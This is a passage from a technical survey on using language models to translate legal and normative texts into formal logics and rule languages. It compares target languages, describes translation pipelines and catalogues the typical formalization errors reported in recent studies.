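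A faithful rule is of little use if no solver can run it. SMT solvers and model checkers are mature tools with many users outside law. Reasoners for defeasible deontic logic are more specialized but fast. Governatori and colleagues prove that their running time grows only linearly with the size of the rule set. The time an SMT solver takes to check a case can grow exponentially as the rules become more detailed. Sasdelli and colleagues consider this a serious problem for a car that has to compare several manoeuvres quickly, but it makes no difference for a handful of complaint rules.

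A model's familiarity with a language is harder to assess because companies seldom publish their training data, but Python is far more common online than defeasible deontic logic. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses Python to represent legal provisions partly for this reason.

Finally, a lawyer should be able to read the formal rule, because the solver cannot check whether it matches the clause. None of the five versions above is easy for a lawyer to read, though Cedar comes close. *Large Language Models and Explainable Law* (2023) proposes having GPT-4 explain the output of CrossJustice, a legal system written in Prolog. It also describes Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. A model's explanation can be wrong, so a readable rule is safer.

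### LegalRuleML, Catala and SLEEC

Three languages designed for norms meet different parts of this list. LegalRuleML is an XML format from the standards body OASIS. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) describes its three parts: metadata about the legal source and its dates, the context in which an interpretation holds, and the rules. It can mark obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and rank conflicting rules. Of the languages here, only LegalRuleML has a standard place to record which version of a law a rule came from. But no solver runs it directly, so Lam and Hashmi convert it into a form of defeasible logic. Sasdelli and colleagues also find it unintuitive for most legal scholars, and even for technicians who do not work with it. LegalRuleML is therefore better for storing and exchanging rules than for writing or running them.

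Catala is a programming language for statutes that specify calculations. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) designed it so that each paragraph of a law has a matching piece of code. A general rule can appear in one place and its exceptions in another, as they often do in statutes. The designers tested Catala on parts of the US tax code and on French family benefits. It handles exceptions and arithmetic well, and its compiler can translate Catala code into ordinary programming languages. It has no built-in obligations or permissions, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends it with both, and with temporal operators.

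Language models can write Catala with some help. *Closing the Loop* cites work by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1, given a few examples, produced Catala code for French tax law that was syntactically valid in 88.8% of cases. Valid syntax does not show that the code represents the law correctly. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), on Dutch insolvency law, takes a more cautious approach in which people write the Catala model by hand and the language model only supplies its inputs.

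SLEEC rules state social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements for robots and other autonomous systems, in the form "when this happens, then respond within this time, unless …". For example, a care robot might have to call for help within five minutes when a patient falls, unless the patient objects, in which case it must do something else. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that each "unless" part replaces the original response and that the last one that applies takes priority, so their order in the text sets their priority. SLEEC handles deadlines and exceptions well, and *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that lawyers and philosophers without technical training have been able to use it. But its rules specify responses to events, so they suit a duty to acknowledge a complaint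 better than a permission to close one.

So far, people have written SLEEC rules themselves, and language models have mostly helped with related tasks. Checkers treat the actions named in the rules as unrelated, although common sense connects many of them, so the 2024 paper uses language models to supply these connections. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) use a language model to explain in plain English why two rules conflict, based on the violating run that a model checker returns. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for writing and debugging the rules, built from components that its developers had applied in nine case studies. None of this work measures how accurately a language model would translate a written norm into SLEEC.

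### Does the language affect the translation?

The best way to compare formal languages is to give models the same text and change only the target language. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) did this with logic puzzles. Seven models, most of them small, translated the puzzles into four languages, and a solver worked out the answers. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", led to correct answers 65% of the time on average. The same logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library, reached 60%. Answer set programming, a relative of Prolog, reached 54%, and Pyke, a simple language of if-then rules, reached 46%.

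The gap between the two notations for first-order logic is less than twice the statistical uncertainty, so it may be chance. If it is real, the notation must be the cause, because the same prover solved both. The ranking of the languages also changed from model to model. Llama-8B averaged 7% with answer set programming and 55% with NLTK, while DeepSeek-R1, when allowed long outputs, did best with answer set programming (89%). Beiser and colleagues suspect that the amount of each language in the training data explains the differences, but they did not test this.

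The models often confused answer set programming's two kinds of negation, one for "this is false" and another for "this cannot be shown". This error bears directly on norms. In the complaint clause, the first kind would mean that the consumer refused consent, and the second that the file has no record of consent.

An equivalent experiment on legal norms is hard to find. The closest is *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026), which used 95 real legal decision models. It kept the target language the same and varied the information given to the language model. Specifying the required inputs and outputs made the results 37–54% more similar in structure to the expert versions, while labels for semantic roles, which mark who does what to whom, hardly helped. A fixed vocabulary may therefore matter more than the choice of language. However, similar structure does not guarantee the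 same legal outcome, and the paper measures the two separately.

### Intermediate languages

A model can write a simpler intermediate language, which an ordinary program then converts into the final one. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses this method for temporal logic. Its intermediate language replaces symbols with words, so the first LTL version of the complaint clause would read "always, if close, then consent or doneC or doneD or doneE". After a fixed program converts this into a formula, another program rejects formulas that can never be true or can never be false, and a repair step tries to fix them.

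Quansah and Bonnah trained a model with three billion parameters on technical requirements from 13 fields, such as robotics and medical devices. On new requirements, 27.8% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the reference when it wrote in an intermediate language, compared with 16.7% when it wrote LTL directly. This was the largest drop from removing any single component, although the paper says the largest came from removing training with feedback from the checker. The wording of the intermediate language doesn't explain the whole drop, because the language also made it possible to block ungrammatical output during generation, and removing that feature alone lowered the result by 2.5 points.

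The low overall score matters as much as the improvement. The checks missed 71.6% of the errors, so about half of all outputs were wrong formulas that passed. In a sample of 100 such errors, 41% came from grouping the parts of a formula incorrectly. Plain words do not prevent this, because "not p and q" can mean that p is false and q is true, or that p and q are not both true, and the paper's definition of the intermediate language includes no brackets to distinguish them. The software evidently uses brackets, since its repair step balances them, and a lawyer who reads the intermediate version needs to see them too.

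The general-purpose models in the comparison (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored at most 15.4%. They date from 2024, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do.

Sasdelli and colleagues propose an intermediate form for people rather than models. Lawyers, logicians and engineers tend to use different formalisms, and every translation between them can introduce an unnoticed error. Chains of machine translation carry the same risk, unless a fixed program that someone has checked does the conversion.

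### Deontic logic or plain logic with good tools

Researchers have long disagreed about whether norms need their own logic. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that they do, because people can violate an obligation without creating a contradiction and can sometimes make up for the violation afterwards. Governatori illustrates the problem with an invented privacy act, which bans collecting personal information without a court order but excuses a collector who destroys the information before looking at it. The act also bans collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. In the example, a company collects both kinds without a court order, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. This excuses the company for collecting the personal information but doesn't mean it was permitted to do so, so collecting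 the medical information is still a violation. Governatori's version of the act in linear temporal logic (LTL) misses this violation.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. Governatori expressed "permitted" as "will happen at some point", which means something quite different. They write three LTL formulas that sort every possible run into compliant, excused or violating. The formula for violations is

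```
F (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))
```

where F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". At some point there is no court order, and the company collects either medical information or personal information that it never destroys. This correctly classifies the company's conduct as a violation.

Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can separate lawful runs from unlawful ones, but their formulas leave out part of the act. The ban on medical information depends on whether collecting personal information is permitted, and they replace this condition with the court order, currently the only source of permission. If the legislature added a second source, such as the person's consent, someone would have to notice that the medical rule also needed changing. In deontic logic, the rule "if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information" would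 cover the new case without change.

The case for plain logic is mostly practical. Han and colleagues wrote their tax program in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and say that any language able to run the rules would do. Still, Lean allowed a coding agent to prove that individual functions matched the reference version. Defeasible deontic logic has far fewer such tools. It is also rare, but the models that Horner and colleagues tested still chose the right deontic operator for every atom they annotated, so unfamiliar notation may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

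Deontic logic is worth the added complexity when rules refer to each other's permissions, when breaches have legal consequences, or when the rules are amended often. For a calculation or a simple yes-or-no check, its extra symbols add no information. Many documents contain several kinds of norm, and contracts mix them so thoroughly that researchers have designed a separate language, Symboleo, for contracts. The table therefore matches languages to individual norms rather than to whole documents.

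| Kind of norm | Suitable language | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation of a tax, fee or benefit | Catala, Python or Lean | Arithmetic, with exceptions close to the statute in Catala |
| Definition of a status, such as citizenship | Prolog | Conditions that build on one another |
| Ban with exceptions that other rules rely on | Defeasible deontic logic | Explicit permissions and rankings |
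| Duty with a penalty or remedy after a breach | Defeasible deontic logic with ⊗ | Fallback duties |
| Required order of events in a system | Linear temporal logic | Model checkers that cover every run |
| Response within a time limit by a robot or agent | SLEEC | Deadlines and readable exceptions |
| Numerical limits that might conflict | SMT-LIB | Search for contradictions and loopholes |
| Permission for a single request | Cedar | Immediate decision, with refusal as the default |
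| Rules to be archived or exchanged with their sources | LegalRuleML, plus a language that runs | Record of versions, dates and jurisdictions |

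## Translating the text step by step

Once someone has chosen the target language, translating a text takes five steps: splitting it into pieces, fixing a vocabulary, writing the rules for each piece, linking pieces that refer to each other, and merging the results into one rule set. A language model can do several of these steps in a single request, so the translator has to decide how many to include in each request.

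Horner and colleagues tried the same task in several ways, so their results are especially informative about this choice. They had an expert formalization of 66 snippets of the Australian Code. They tested eight models on the 22 snippets from section 8.2.1(a)–(c) and kept the other 44 as training material. They scored the models against the expert version of the 22 snippets (the gold standard), in which they counted 69 atoms and 52 rules. Dragoni's group had counted fewer of both in the same sections, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

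### Splitting the text

Legal drafters often spread one norm over several levels of a list. In one snippet from the Code, the lowest level mentions only advising consumers of the resolution of their complaint. The words that make this a duty, "A Supplier must take the following actions", stand three levels higher. Each snippet therefore has to include every line above it. With those lines in place, the expert's translation is short:

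complaint(X), resolution(X) ⇒ O informResolution(X)

Working out which part of a sentence depends on which is harder. According to *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), models find the relevant words of a statute but attach them to the wrong part of its logical structure. An exception to one paragraph could then become an exception to the whole section. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a similar problem in translations into PROLEG, a Prolog-based language first built for Japanese civil law. The model could not reliably tell a general rule from its subrules, so it was inconsistent about which content it put in each.

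*From Statute to Control Flow* links each part of a formal rule (its trigger, operator, conditions and effects) to the exact words it came from. A model can still match words to the wrong part, but a reviewer can see the match without reconstructing the model's reasoning.

### Fixing the vocabulary

Rules work together only if they share atoms. The expert version of the Code uses a single atom, resolvable15Days, wherever it matters whether the supplier can resolve a complaint within 15 days. Most of the models, working on one snippet at a time, used different names in different snippets, such as resolveIn15Days, resolvedBy15Days and cannotResolveIn15Days. A reasoner treats these as unrelated statements, so if a clerk records one of them, a rule that depends on a different one does not apply. The names also differ in meaning, since a supplier may be able to resolve a complaint in time and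 still fail to do so. The models rarely reused atoms across snippets, except complaint(X), which the prompt had told them to use.

Horner and colleagues tried three ways of getting the models to reuse atoms. When they included the earlier snippets and their translations in the conversation, the scores fell slightly, perhaps because the extra text distracted the models. When they sent only a list of earlier atoms, the models reused more of them, but often where they did not fit, so the researchers dropped the idea. Finally, they put all the snippets into one prompt. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini then wrote between 58 and 64 atoms each, down from between 77 and 96, but they often combined facts that needed separate rules into one. OpenAI's o3 did not follow the required output structure, so the researchers could not score it.

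The failed list is weak evidence against fixed vocabularies because its names, such as acknowledgeImmediately(X), had no definitions and came from the models' own work on earlier snippets. A list that someone wrote after reading the whole text, with a definition for each atom, might work much better.

In the first stage of the study's two-stage pipeline, a model extracted atoms from a snippet and briefly defined each one. In the second, a model used the text and these atoms to write the rules. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the four models tried for extraction, but with its atoms the pipeline matched only 49 of the 69 gold atoms, compared with 56 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote atoms and rules together. Changing the second-stage model made little difference, and Horner and colleagues infer that most errors came from extraction.

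That inference is plausible, because the second stage depends on the first stage's output. The extraction prompt may have added to the problem. It called for atoms as small as possible, but preferred longer ones for the conclusions of rules. To follow this instruction, a model has to work out a rule before it has the atoms needed to write it.

The clearest evidence for agreeing on a vocabulary before translating comes from an experiment with human coders. Horner and colleagues cite this experiment by Witt and colleagues, in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When the coders worked independently, about half of their terms and 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, this rose to 85% of terms and between 26% and 53% of rules, so they still disagreed about roughly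 half of the rules or more.

The best comparison for language models is still *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, whose results also favour a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary the model generates takes no preparation and may include distinctions nobody had thought to list, which helps on a first pass through an unfamiliar text. A fixed vocabulary makes the rules fit together, but it can leave out something a later clause needs, as Sergot's group found with the British Nationality Act.

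A sensible compromise is to have a model propose atoms for the whole text, have a person merge and define them, and only then write the rules. The vocabulary then has to stay open to revision. Horner and colleagues suggest automating the merging by grouping similar atoms and asking a model which to combine. Amazon's system for checking compliance also merges variables by clustering.

The vocabulary also needs to keep definitions separate from duties. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes norms that direct behaviour from norms that establish what counts as, for example, an employee or an adult. It includes a case in which GPT-4 wrote a classification directly into a rule instead of defining it separately. Such code may give correct answers until the law changes. If ten rules each contain the condition "18 or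 older" and the legislature changes the age of majority, someone has to find and correct all ten. With a separately defined atom "adult" in those rules, only the definition has to be corrected.

### Writing the rules

The most successful prompt in the study handles one snippet at a time and sets out four steps: define the atoms, work out the if-then structure, identify the deontic operators, and write the rules in the required format. Each rule may have only one conclusion, and no atom may appear on both sides of a rule. Every atom ends in "(X)", and because X is the only variable, any information about who must tell whom has to go into the atom's name.

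Three worked examples from other parts of the Code follow. One of them concerns suppliers to whom Australia's Privacy Act does not apply. They must keep personal information about a complaint confidential "except as required to manage a Complaint with the TIO" (the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman) or with the consumer's express consent. The prompt gives this translation:

```
complaintHandlingProcess(X), personalInformation(X),
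  ¬subjectPrivacyAct(X) ⇒ O ¬discloseInformation(X)
personalInformation(X), requestFromTIO(X)
  ⇒ O discloseInformation(X)
consentDisclosurePersonalInformation(X)
  ⇒ P discloseInformation(X)
```

The second rule obliges the supplier to disclose information when the ombudsman asks for it. The clause can also be read as only lifting the ban in that case, with any duty to disclose coming from elsewhere. A model that imitates the example may therefore turn other exceptions into duties.

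To score the output, Horner and colleagues put each rule through six questions about its form and meaning. A rule that passes all six scores 1, and a rule that fails at the fifth scores 0.6. The score for a snippet is the average of its rules' scores, halved if the translation is incomplete. Suppose a model writes two rules for a snippet, one perfect and one that fails at the fifth question, and leaves out a third rule that the snippet requires. The score is then

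0.5 × (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4

If nothing were missing, the same two rules would score 0.8. The penalty doesn't depend on how important the missing part is, so a translation of the complaint clause with four perfect permissions and no ban would still score 0.5. A second, stricter version of the score counts only perfect formalizations.

The researchers also compared the models' output directly with the gold standard. A model's rule fully matches a gold rule if its conditions and conclusion mean the same as the gold rule's, and each gold rule can match only one of the model's rules. The table shows the results for four of the models. For fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of the task), it shows the best of three settings.

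| Method | Model | Atoms written | Gold atoms matched (of 69) | Rules written | Gold rules fully matched (of 52) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One snippet at a time | o3 | 93 | 58 | 57 | 36 |
| One snippet at a time | o4-mini | 96 | 57 | 51 | 30 |
| One snippet at a time | DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 56 | 47 | 31 |
| One snippet at a time | GPT-4o | 77 | 56 | 47 | 32 |
| All snippets at once | o4-mini | 64 | 52 | 47 | 36 |
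| All snippets at once | DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 50 | 31 | 23 |
| All snippets at once | GPT-4o | 64 | 54 | 36 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned | GPT-4o | 71 | 57 | 45 | 36 |
| Two stages | DeepSeek-R1 for both | 73 | 49 | 44 | 27 |
| Two stages | DeepSeek-R1, then GPT-4o | 72 | 49 | 44 | 29 |

Three quite different methods reached the highest number of full matches, 36 of 52 (69%). They also produced unmatched rules: 21 for o3, 11 for o4-mini with all the snippets at once, and 9 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. A person has to check each unmatched rule, though some are correct rules that the gold standard lacks or expresses differently.

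The models struggled mostly with getting the conditions right and finding every rule. Given one snippet at a time, o3 wrote rules with the right conclusion for 44 of the 52 gold rules, but eight of those 44 had different conditions from the expert's. It wrote no counterpart for the remaining eight gold rules. Every model always chose the right deontic operator, in all experiments.

The perfect result for operators is probably due largely to the wording of the Code, which introduces its lists of duties with "A Supplier must". *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, 2026) used language models to translate institutional policies into SHACL, a language for checking data stored as a graph. Its system correctly classified 86.9% of the norms as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, but it classified 22 of 75 permissions as obligations.

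The table also shows mixed results for giving a model all the snippets at once. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote fewer rules and matched fewer, which fits the researchers' complaint about lost detail. But o4-mini matched six more gold rules than before while writing four fewer rules overall. With 52 gold rules, that difference could be chance, and anyone translating with a newer model would do well to try both methods on a sample.

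Horner and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 44 remaining snippets and tested it after each of three passes through them. With two of the three settings, the model improved after one pass and then got worse, a sign that it was overfitting, or learning the particular examples too closely. With the third setting, which OpenAI's software had chosen automatically, the model got worse after the first pass, matching 24 gold rules, down from 32 before fine-tuning.

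Even the best fine-tuned model gained only four rules, and the researchers picked the best pass by its results on the test snippets, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would be on new text. The 44 training examples came from the same expert formalization as the test answers, so the model may have learned the expert's coding style along with the task. Someone starting on a different law usually has no such examples to train on.

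*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog and puts more work into the stages before any logic appears. The model first identifies who does what, under which conditions, whether the rule allows it, and any stated exceptions. It then describes the whole traffic scene in plain language, including context the rule leaves unstated. Next, it maps the description to logic with a short explanation, and finally it writes the Prolog code.

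A lawyer could check the plain-language scene without knowing Prolog. But a model that fills in unstated context can also add a condition that is not in the law. It is unclear how much the first stage contributes, because semantic role labels hardly helped in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*.

### Linking cross-references

Three of the four grounds in the complaint clause refer to other clauses. The models wrote suitable atoms for these, such as one for compliance with clause 8.2.1(c), but they never used that atom when they translated clause (c) itself, so no rule could establish that the supplier had complied. A supplier that had done everything in clause (c) would still have no explicit permission to close the complaint unless someone entered its compliance by hand. Showing the models the other snippets did not fix the problem.

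A program can find such gaps without interpreting the law. It lists every atom that appears as a condition and flags any that no rule establishes and no user is supposed to supply.

Repairing the link takes more thought, because "complied with" can mean either not violating a clause or performing the duty it imposes. Suppose clause (c) required a supplier that cannot reach a consumer to send a letter and wait ten days. If the translator uses the first meaning, a supplier that reached the consumer on the first call also counts as having complied, because the duty never arose. It could then close the complaint without consent. The linking rule therefore has to require that the supplier was unable to reach the consumer, sent the letter and waited.

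The translator must also choose how to handle references to other laws. In the confidentiality example, the atom subjectPrivacyAct(X) stands for all of the Privacy Act's provisions on who is subject to it. The translator could formalize those provisions too, but the Privacy Act has cross-references of its own. Leaving the atom for a person to answer is reasonable if that person knows whether X is subject to the Act, as a supplier's legal department presumably would.

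### Merging the parts

Rules that look right separately can fail when combined in one file. In the confidentiality example, a request from the ombudsman triggers both the ban on disclosure and the duty to disclose. Without a ranking of these two rules, the reasoner derives neither obligation. Horner and colleagues left rankings out, so their scores do not cover this part of the work. Kaewsawee records which rule overrides which as a note in the rule set, but leaves reasoning with that information to a separate program.

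*From Statute to Control Flow* avoids conflicts by rewriting the rules so that only one of them can apply. The ban would cover cases without a request from the ombudsman, and the duty would cover cases with one. This has the same drawback as the longer version of the complaint ban, because the reasoner must establish that the exception is absent.

When it is unclear from the text which rule prevails, the method flags the ambiguity for a person instead of letting the model choose. This is a better default because the choice can determine whether conduct is lawful and may be hard to notice in a long list of rankings.

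Horner and colleagues have since revised their paper under the title *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*. The revision adds a two-stage pipeline with a refinement step intended to make the rules more consistent and complete. In the first version, the researchers had proposed such a step to fix broken cross-references. They now also assess errors more strictly, measure completeness more precisely, and include newer models, and they still conclude that well-guided models can come close to an expert's formalization. Because the scoring has changed, differences between the old and new scores cannot be attributed to the refinement step. Measuring its effect requires comparing pipelines that the researchers scored in the same way, with the same model.

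## The errors models make with obligations and permissions

A parser, which checks whether a formula follows the grammar of its language, rejects some wrong rules before they run. A solver can expose others if they contradict another rule or can never apply. But most errors with obligations and permissions produce rules that run normally and give wrong answers. Someone has to compare the rule with the source text to notice these errors.

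### Errors that a parser rejects

Unmatched brackets and unfinished formulas are typical syntax errors. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that parsers and theorem provers catch these errors but cannot detect a wrong operator.

The better models can usually fix their syntax errors. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into code for the SMT solver Z3, and returned any error messages to the model up to three times. After that, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs were usable, but 6.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 28.7% of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's were still unusable.

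However, translations that parse are often wrong. In one test in *FOL-Proof* (2026), 1,288 of 3,000 translations were malformed, and only 692 (40%) of the 1,712 that parsed were correct. Language models acting as judges were little help. One, a Mistral model, accepted 97.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% of the incorrect ones.

Horner and colleagues print several wrong rules that their models wrote for the complaint clause of the Australian Code. One of these rules breaks the format, because the same atom is both a condition and the conclusion:

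```
closeComplaint(X), ¬consent(X), ¬clausesCDEComplied(X)
  ⇒ O closeComplaint(X)
```

An extra instruction in the prompt stopped this error. But the rule also reverses the obligation. If there is no consent and no other ground, it obliges the supplier to close the complaint, while the correct rule, `complaint(X) ⇒ O ¬closeComplaint(X)`, obliges the supplier not to close it. Moving the atom so that the rule parses would not have corrected this second error.

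### Errors that a solver can expose

A rule is dead if no facts can ever trigger it. The unlinked cross-references in the complaint clause produced such rules. With the earlier example of a letter and a ten-day wait for clause (c), the gap looks like this:

```
Wrong:  complaint(X), complied8.2.1.c(X) ⇒ P closeComplaint(X)

Right:  complaint(X), complied8.2.1.c(X) ⇒ P closeComplaint(X)
        unreachable(X), letterSent(X), waitedTenDays(X)
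          ⇒ complied8.2.1.c(X)
```

If a supplier cannot reach the consumer, sends the letter, waits ten days and closes the complaint, the right version permits this but the wrong version treats it as a breach. An analyst can find the error by entering these facts into a defeasible logic reasoner and seeing that the permission does not follow. An SMT solver is less useful because it may assume that the supplier complied with clause (c).

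Using several names for one concept can also make a rule dead. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, translate 15 software requirements five times each. The models often created one atom for a successful connection and another for an unsuccessful one, when they could have negated the first. Consider a requirement to try again if the connection fails:

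```
Wrong:  G (connectionUnsuccessful → F retry)
Right:  G (¬connectionSuccessful → F retry)
```

If the system records only whether the connection succeeded, the right formula requires a retry after a failed connection, but the wrong one does not. An analyst can expose the problem by checking with a solver whether a connection can be both successful and unsuccessful, since the solver returns "satisfiable". The names resolvable15Days and cannotResolveIn15Days in Horner's study create the same problem. In both cases, the analyst has to suspect a particular pair of names before running the check.

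Contradictions are easier to find, but they do not always indicate an error. In the correct translation of the complaint clause, the ban conflicts with each permission until someone ranks them. When a solver reports a conflict, a person therefore has to decide whether a ranking is missing or a rule is wrong.

### Errors that only the source text reveals

The complaint clause is also the best source of errors that cause no warning. Horner and colleagues print all the wrong rules in this table except the one with "and". They describe that error but give no example. The right rules assume that each permission ranks above the ban.

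| Error | Wrong rule | Right rule | Case with different results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission written as obligation | `complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ O closeComplaint(X)` | `complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ P closeComplaint(X)` | The consumer consents, but the supplier keeps the complaint open until a refund arrives. The wrong rule makes this a breach. |
| "Only if" read as "if" | The four permissions alone | The four permissions and `complaint(X) ⇒ O ¬closeComplaint(X)` | The supplier closes a complaint on arrival. Only the right version makes this a breach. |
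| "Or" written as "and" | `complaint(X), consentConsumer(X), complied8.2.1.c(X), complied8.2.1.d(X), complied8.2.1.e(X) ⇒ P closeComplaint(X)` | A separate permission for each ground | The consumer consents, but no other ground exists. Only the right version permits closing. |
| Invented ground | `informResolution(X) ⇒ P closeComplaint(X)` | No such rule | The supplier informs the consumer of its decision and closes the complaint without consent. The wrong rule permits this. |
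| Too many conditions | `¬consentConsumer(X), ¬compliedWithClauseC(X), ¬compliedWithClauseD(X), ¬compliedWithClauseE(X) ⇒ F closeComplaint(X)` | `complaint(X) ⇒ O ¬closeComplaint(X)` | The file contains nothing about consent. Only the right rule forbids closing. |

The ban with too many conditions, discussed earlier, is a milder error than the others. The invented ground for closure is more dangerous because suppliers routinely tell consumers how they have resolved a complaint, so the rule would permit many closures that the clause forbids. The rule also looks sensible to a reader who does not have the clause at hand.

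**Missing bans.** Losing the ban in "only if" is not peculiar to legal texts or older models. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini translated it as

```
G ((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override)
```

where "auto" means that an automatic mode is selected, "override" that manual override is permitted, and X means "in the next step". The formula guarantees the override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid it when one of them does. A correct version would also need something like

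```
G ((auto ∧ (emcon ∨ hero)) → X ¬override)
```

If the system permits an override during EMCON, the first formula remains true and the second becomes false. Only 5 of the 30 translations of this requirement were correct, and four of the six models failed on all five attempts.

The models had similar trouble with a requirement that only the user who started a call may talk while the others listen. Their formulas often covered the person talking or the people listening, but not both, and only 8 of 30 were correct. If a formula merely allows the caller to talk, a second user can also talk without violating it.

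**"And" and "or".** An atom's name can hide a confusion between "and" and "or". In the rule that broke Horner's format, clausesCDEComplied combines three clauses, and complying with any one of them is enough to close a complaint. A clerk who reads the name as "all three" will enter "false" for a supplier that has complied with only one.

The right connective can also be unclear. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* describes a German traffic rule about a lane "designated for traffic travelling straight ahead or turning left". When GPT-4.1 translated the rule directly into Prolog, it wrote "and", which the paper counts as an error. With "and", the rule does not apply to a lane marked only for straight ahead, as it would with "or". But a lane with a combined arrow is designated for both directions, so "and" is also defensible.

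**Lost links between conditions.** Another rule in the same dataset forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross a solid white line. All three translation methods failed to connect the width of the lane to the ban. If a translation reduces the condition to "narrow lane", it also forbids passing a bicycle where there is room to do so without crossing the line. If it drops the width condition, it forbids overtaking on every road with a solid line, although a neighbouring rule allows overtaking if drivers do not touch the line and keep a safe distance from others.

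Time limits can disappear in a similar way. GPT-4.1 tended to turn rules such as "Stop until the light turns green" into bans with no end, so the formal rule still requires the car to stand still after the light turns green. This is partly because Prolog has no built-in "until".

### The rules that resisted repair in Texas

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on statutes and more recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 formalized 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code for an SMT solver. A roundtrip check translated each formal rule back into English, formalized that English again and compared the two formal versions. If they differed, the models tried to repair the translation. Three repair methods all failed on 26 rules, and Amrollahi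 and colleagues found four recurring patterns among them.

Two translations of the same rule can differ when the fixed list of atoms lacks one that the rule needs. The model uses the closest available atom instead, and may choose a different one the second time. The translations can also differ when a condition contains nested "and"s and "or"s, which the model may group differently each time.

The third pattern is an inverted exception. The paper prints no example, but Virginia's rule on emergency vehicles shows how it works. Drivers must pull over and stop for an approaching emergency vehicle unless a police officer directs otherwise:

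```
Wrong:  emergencyVehicle(X), officerDirects(X) ⇒ O stop(X)
Right:  emergencyVehicle(X), ¬officerDirects(X) ⇒ O stop(X)
```

The inverted rule does not require a driver to stop when an ambulance approaches and no officer is nearby, although the correct rule does. In the Texas study, this error arose when the model described the exception in English as if it were a positive rule, and the next translation then encoded the opposite of the original meaning.

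The fourth is a numeric threshold that loses the variable it depends on. The US cap on the deduction for state and local taxes, discussed earlier, is a good illustration, because it depends on income:

```
Wrong:  cap = 40,000
Right:  cap = max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.3 × max(0, income − 500,000))
```

The correct cap for a filer with an income of $550,000 is $25,000. If the filer claims $30,000, the wrong rule allows all of it, including $5,000 that should be disallowed. The two rules always give the same result for incomes below $500,000, so tests on ordinary incomes would not reveal the error.

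These patterns show where repeated translation loses meaning, but the first formalization may still be correct. One researcher read 11 formalizations that had failed the roundtrip check and judged eight faithful, while the other three each got a minor detail wrong. The sample is small and comes only from Claude's output, but it suggests that an error such as an inverted exception may appear only when a correct formalization is translated back into English.

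### Assumptions that the text does not contain

A translation can also be wrong because it contains too much. Wang and colleagues give the example of a contract clause that obliges each party to return all materials on request. The formal version included several additional rules, among them one about duties that survive, or continue after, the return. They do not print the formulas, but such a rule could look like this:

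```
Added:  returnedMaterials(X) ⇒ O ¬disclose(X)
Right:  no such rule
```

Suppose a party returns every document and then tells a colleague what it remembers. The added rule makes this a breach. The clause itself doesn't cover it, though another part of the contract might. Many confidentiality agreements do prohibit such disclosure, so the added rule is plausible and easy to miss.

The prompt encouraged this error by including an instruction to write out assumptions from the contract's context as logical statements, so it is unclear how often the models would add such rules without that instruction. Forbidding all additions would cause a different problem, because formal rules often depend on facts that no drafter would bother to write down. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the omission of one such fact, "Cats are animals", as an error. A reasonable compromise is to let the model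 propose assumptions but keep them separate from the rules taken from the text, so that a lawyer can accept or reject each one.

### Which errors have faded

Deontic labels have improved the most. In Horner's study, the permission became an obligation under an early version of the prompt, and the error did not recur with later versions. Stronger models explain only part of the improvement. Horner's group improved its results partly by changing the prompt, and in 2016 Dragoni's rule-based program had already given the right label to 47 of the 49 atoms it identified correctly. Kaewsawee's system still often mistook permissions for obligations in institutional policies.

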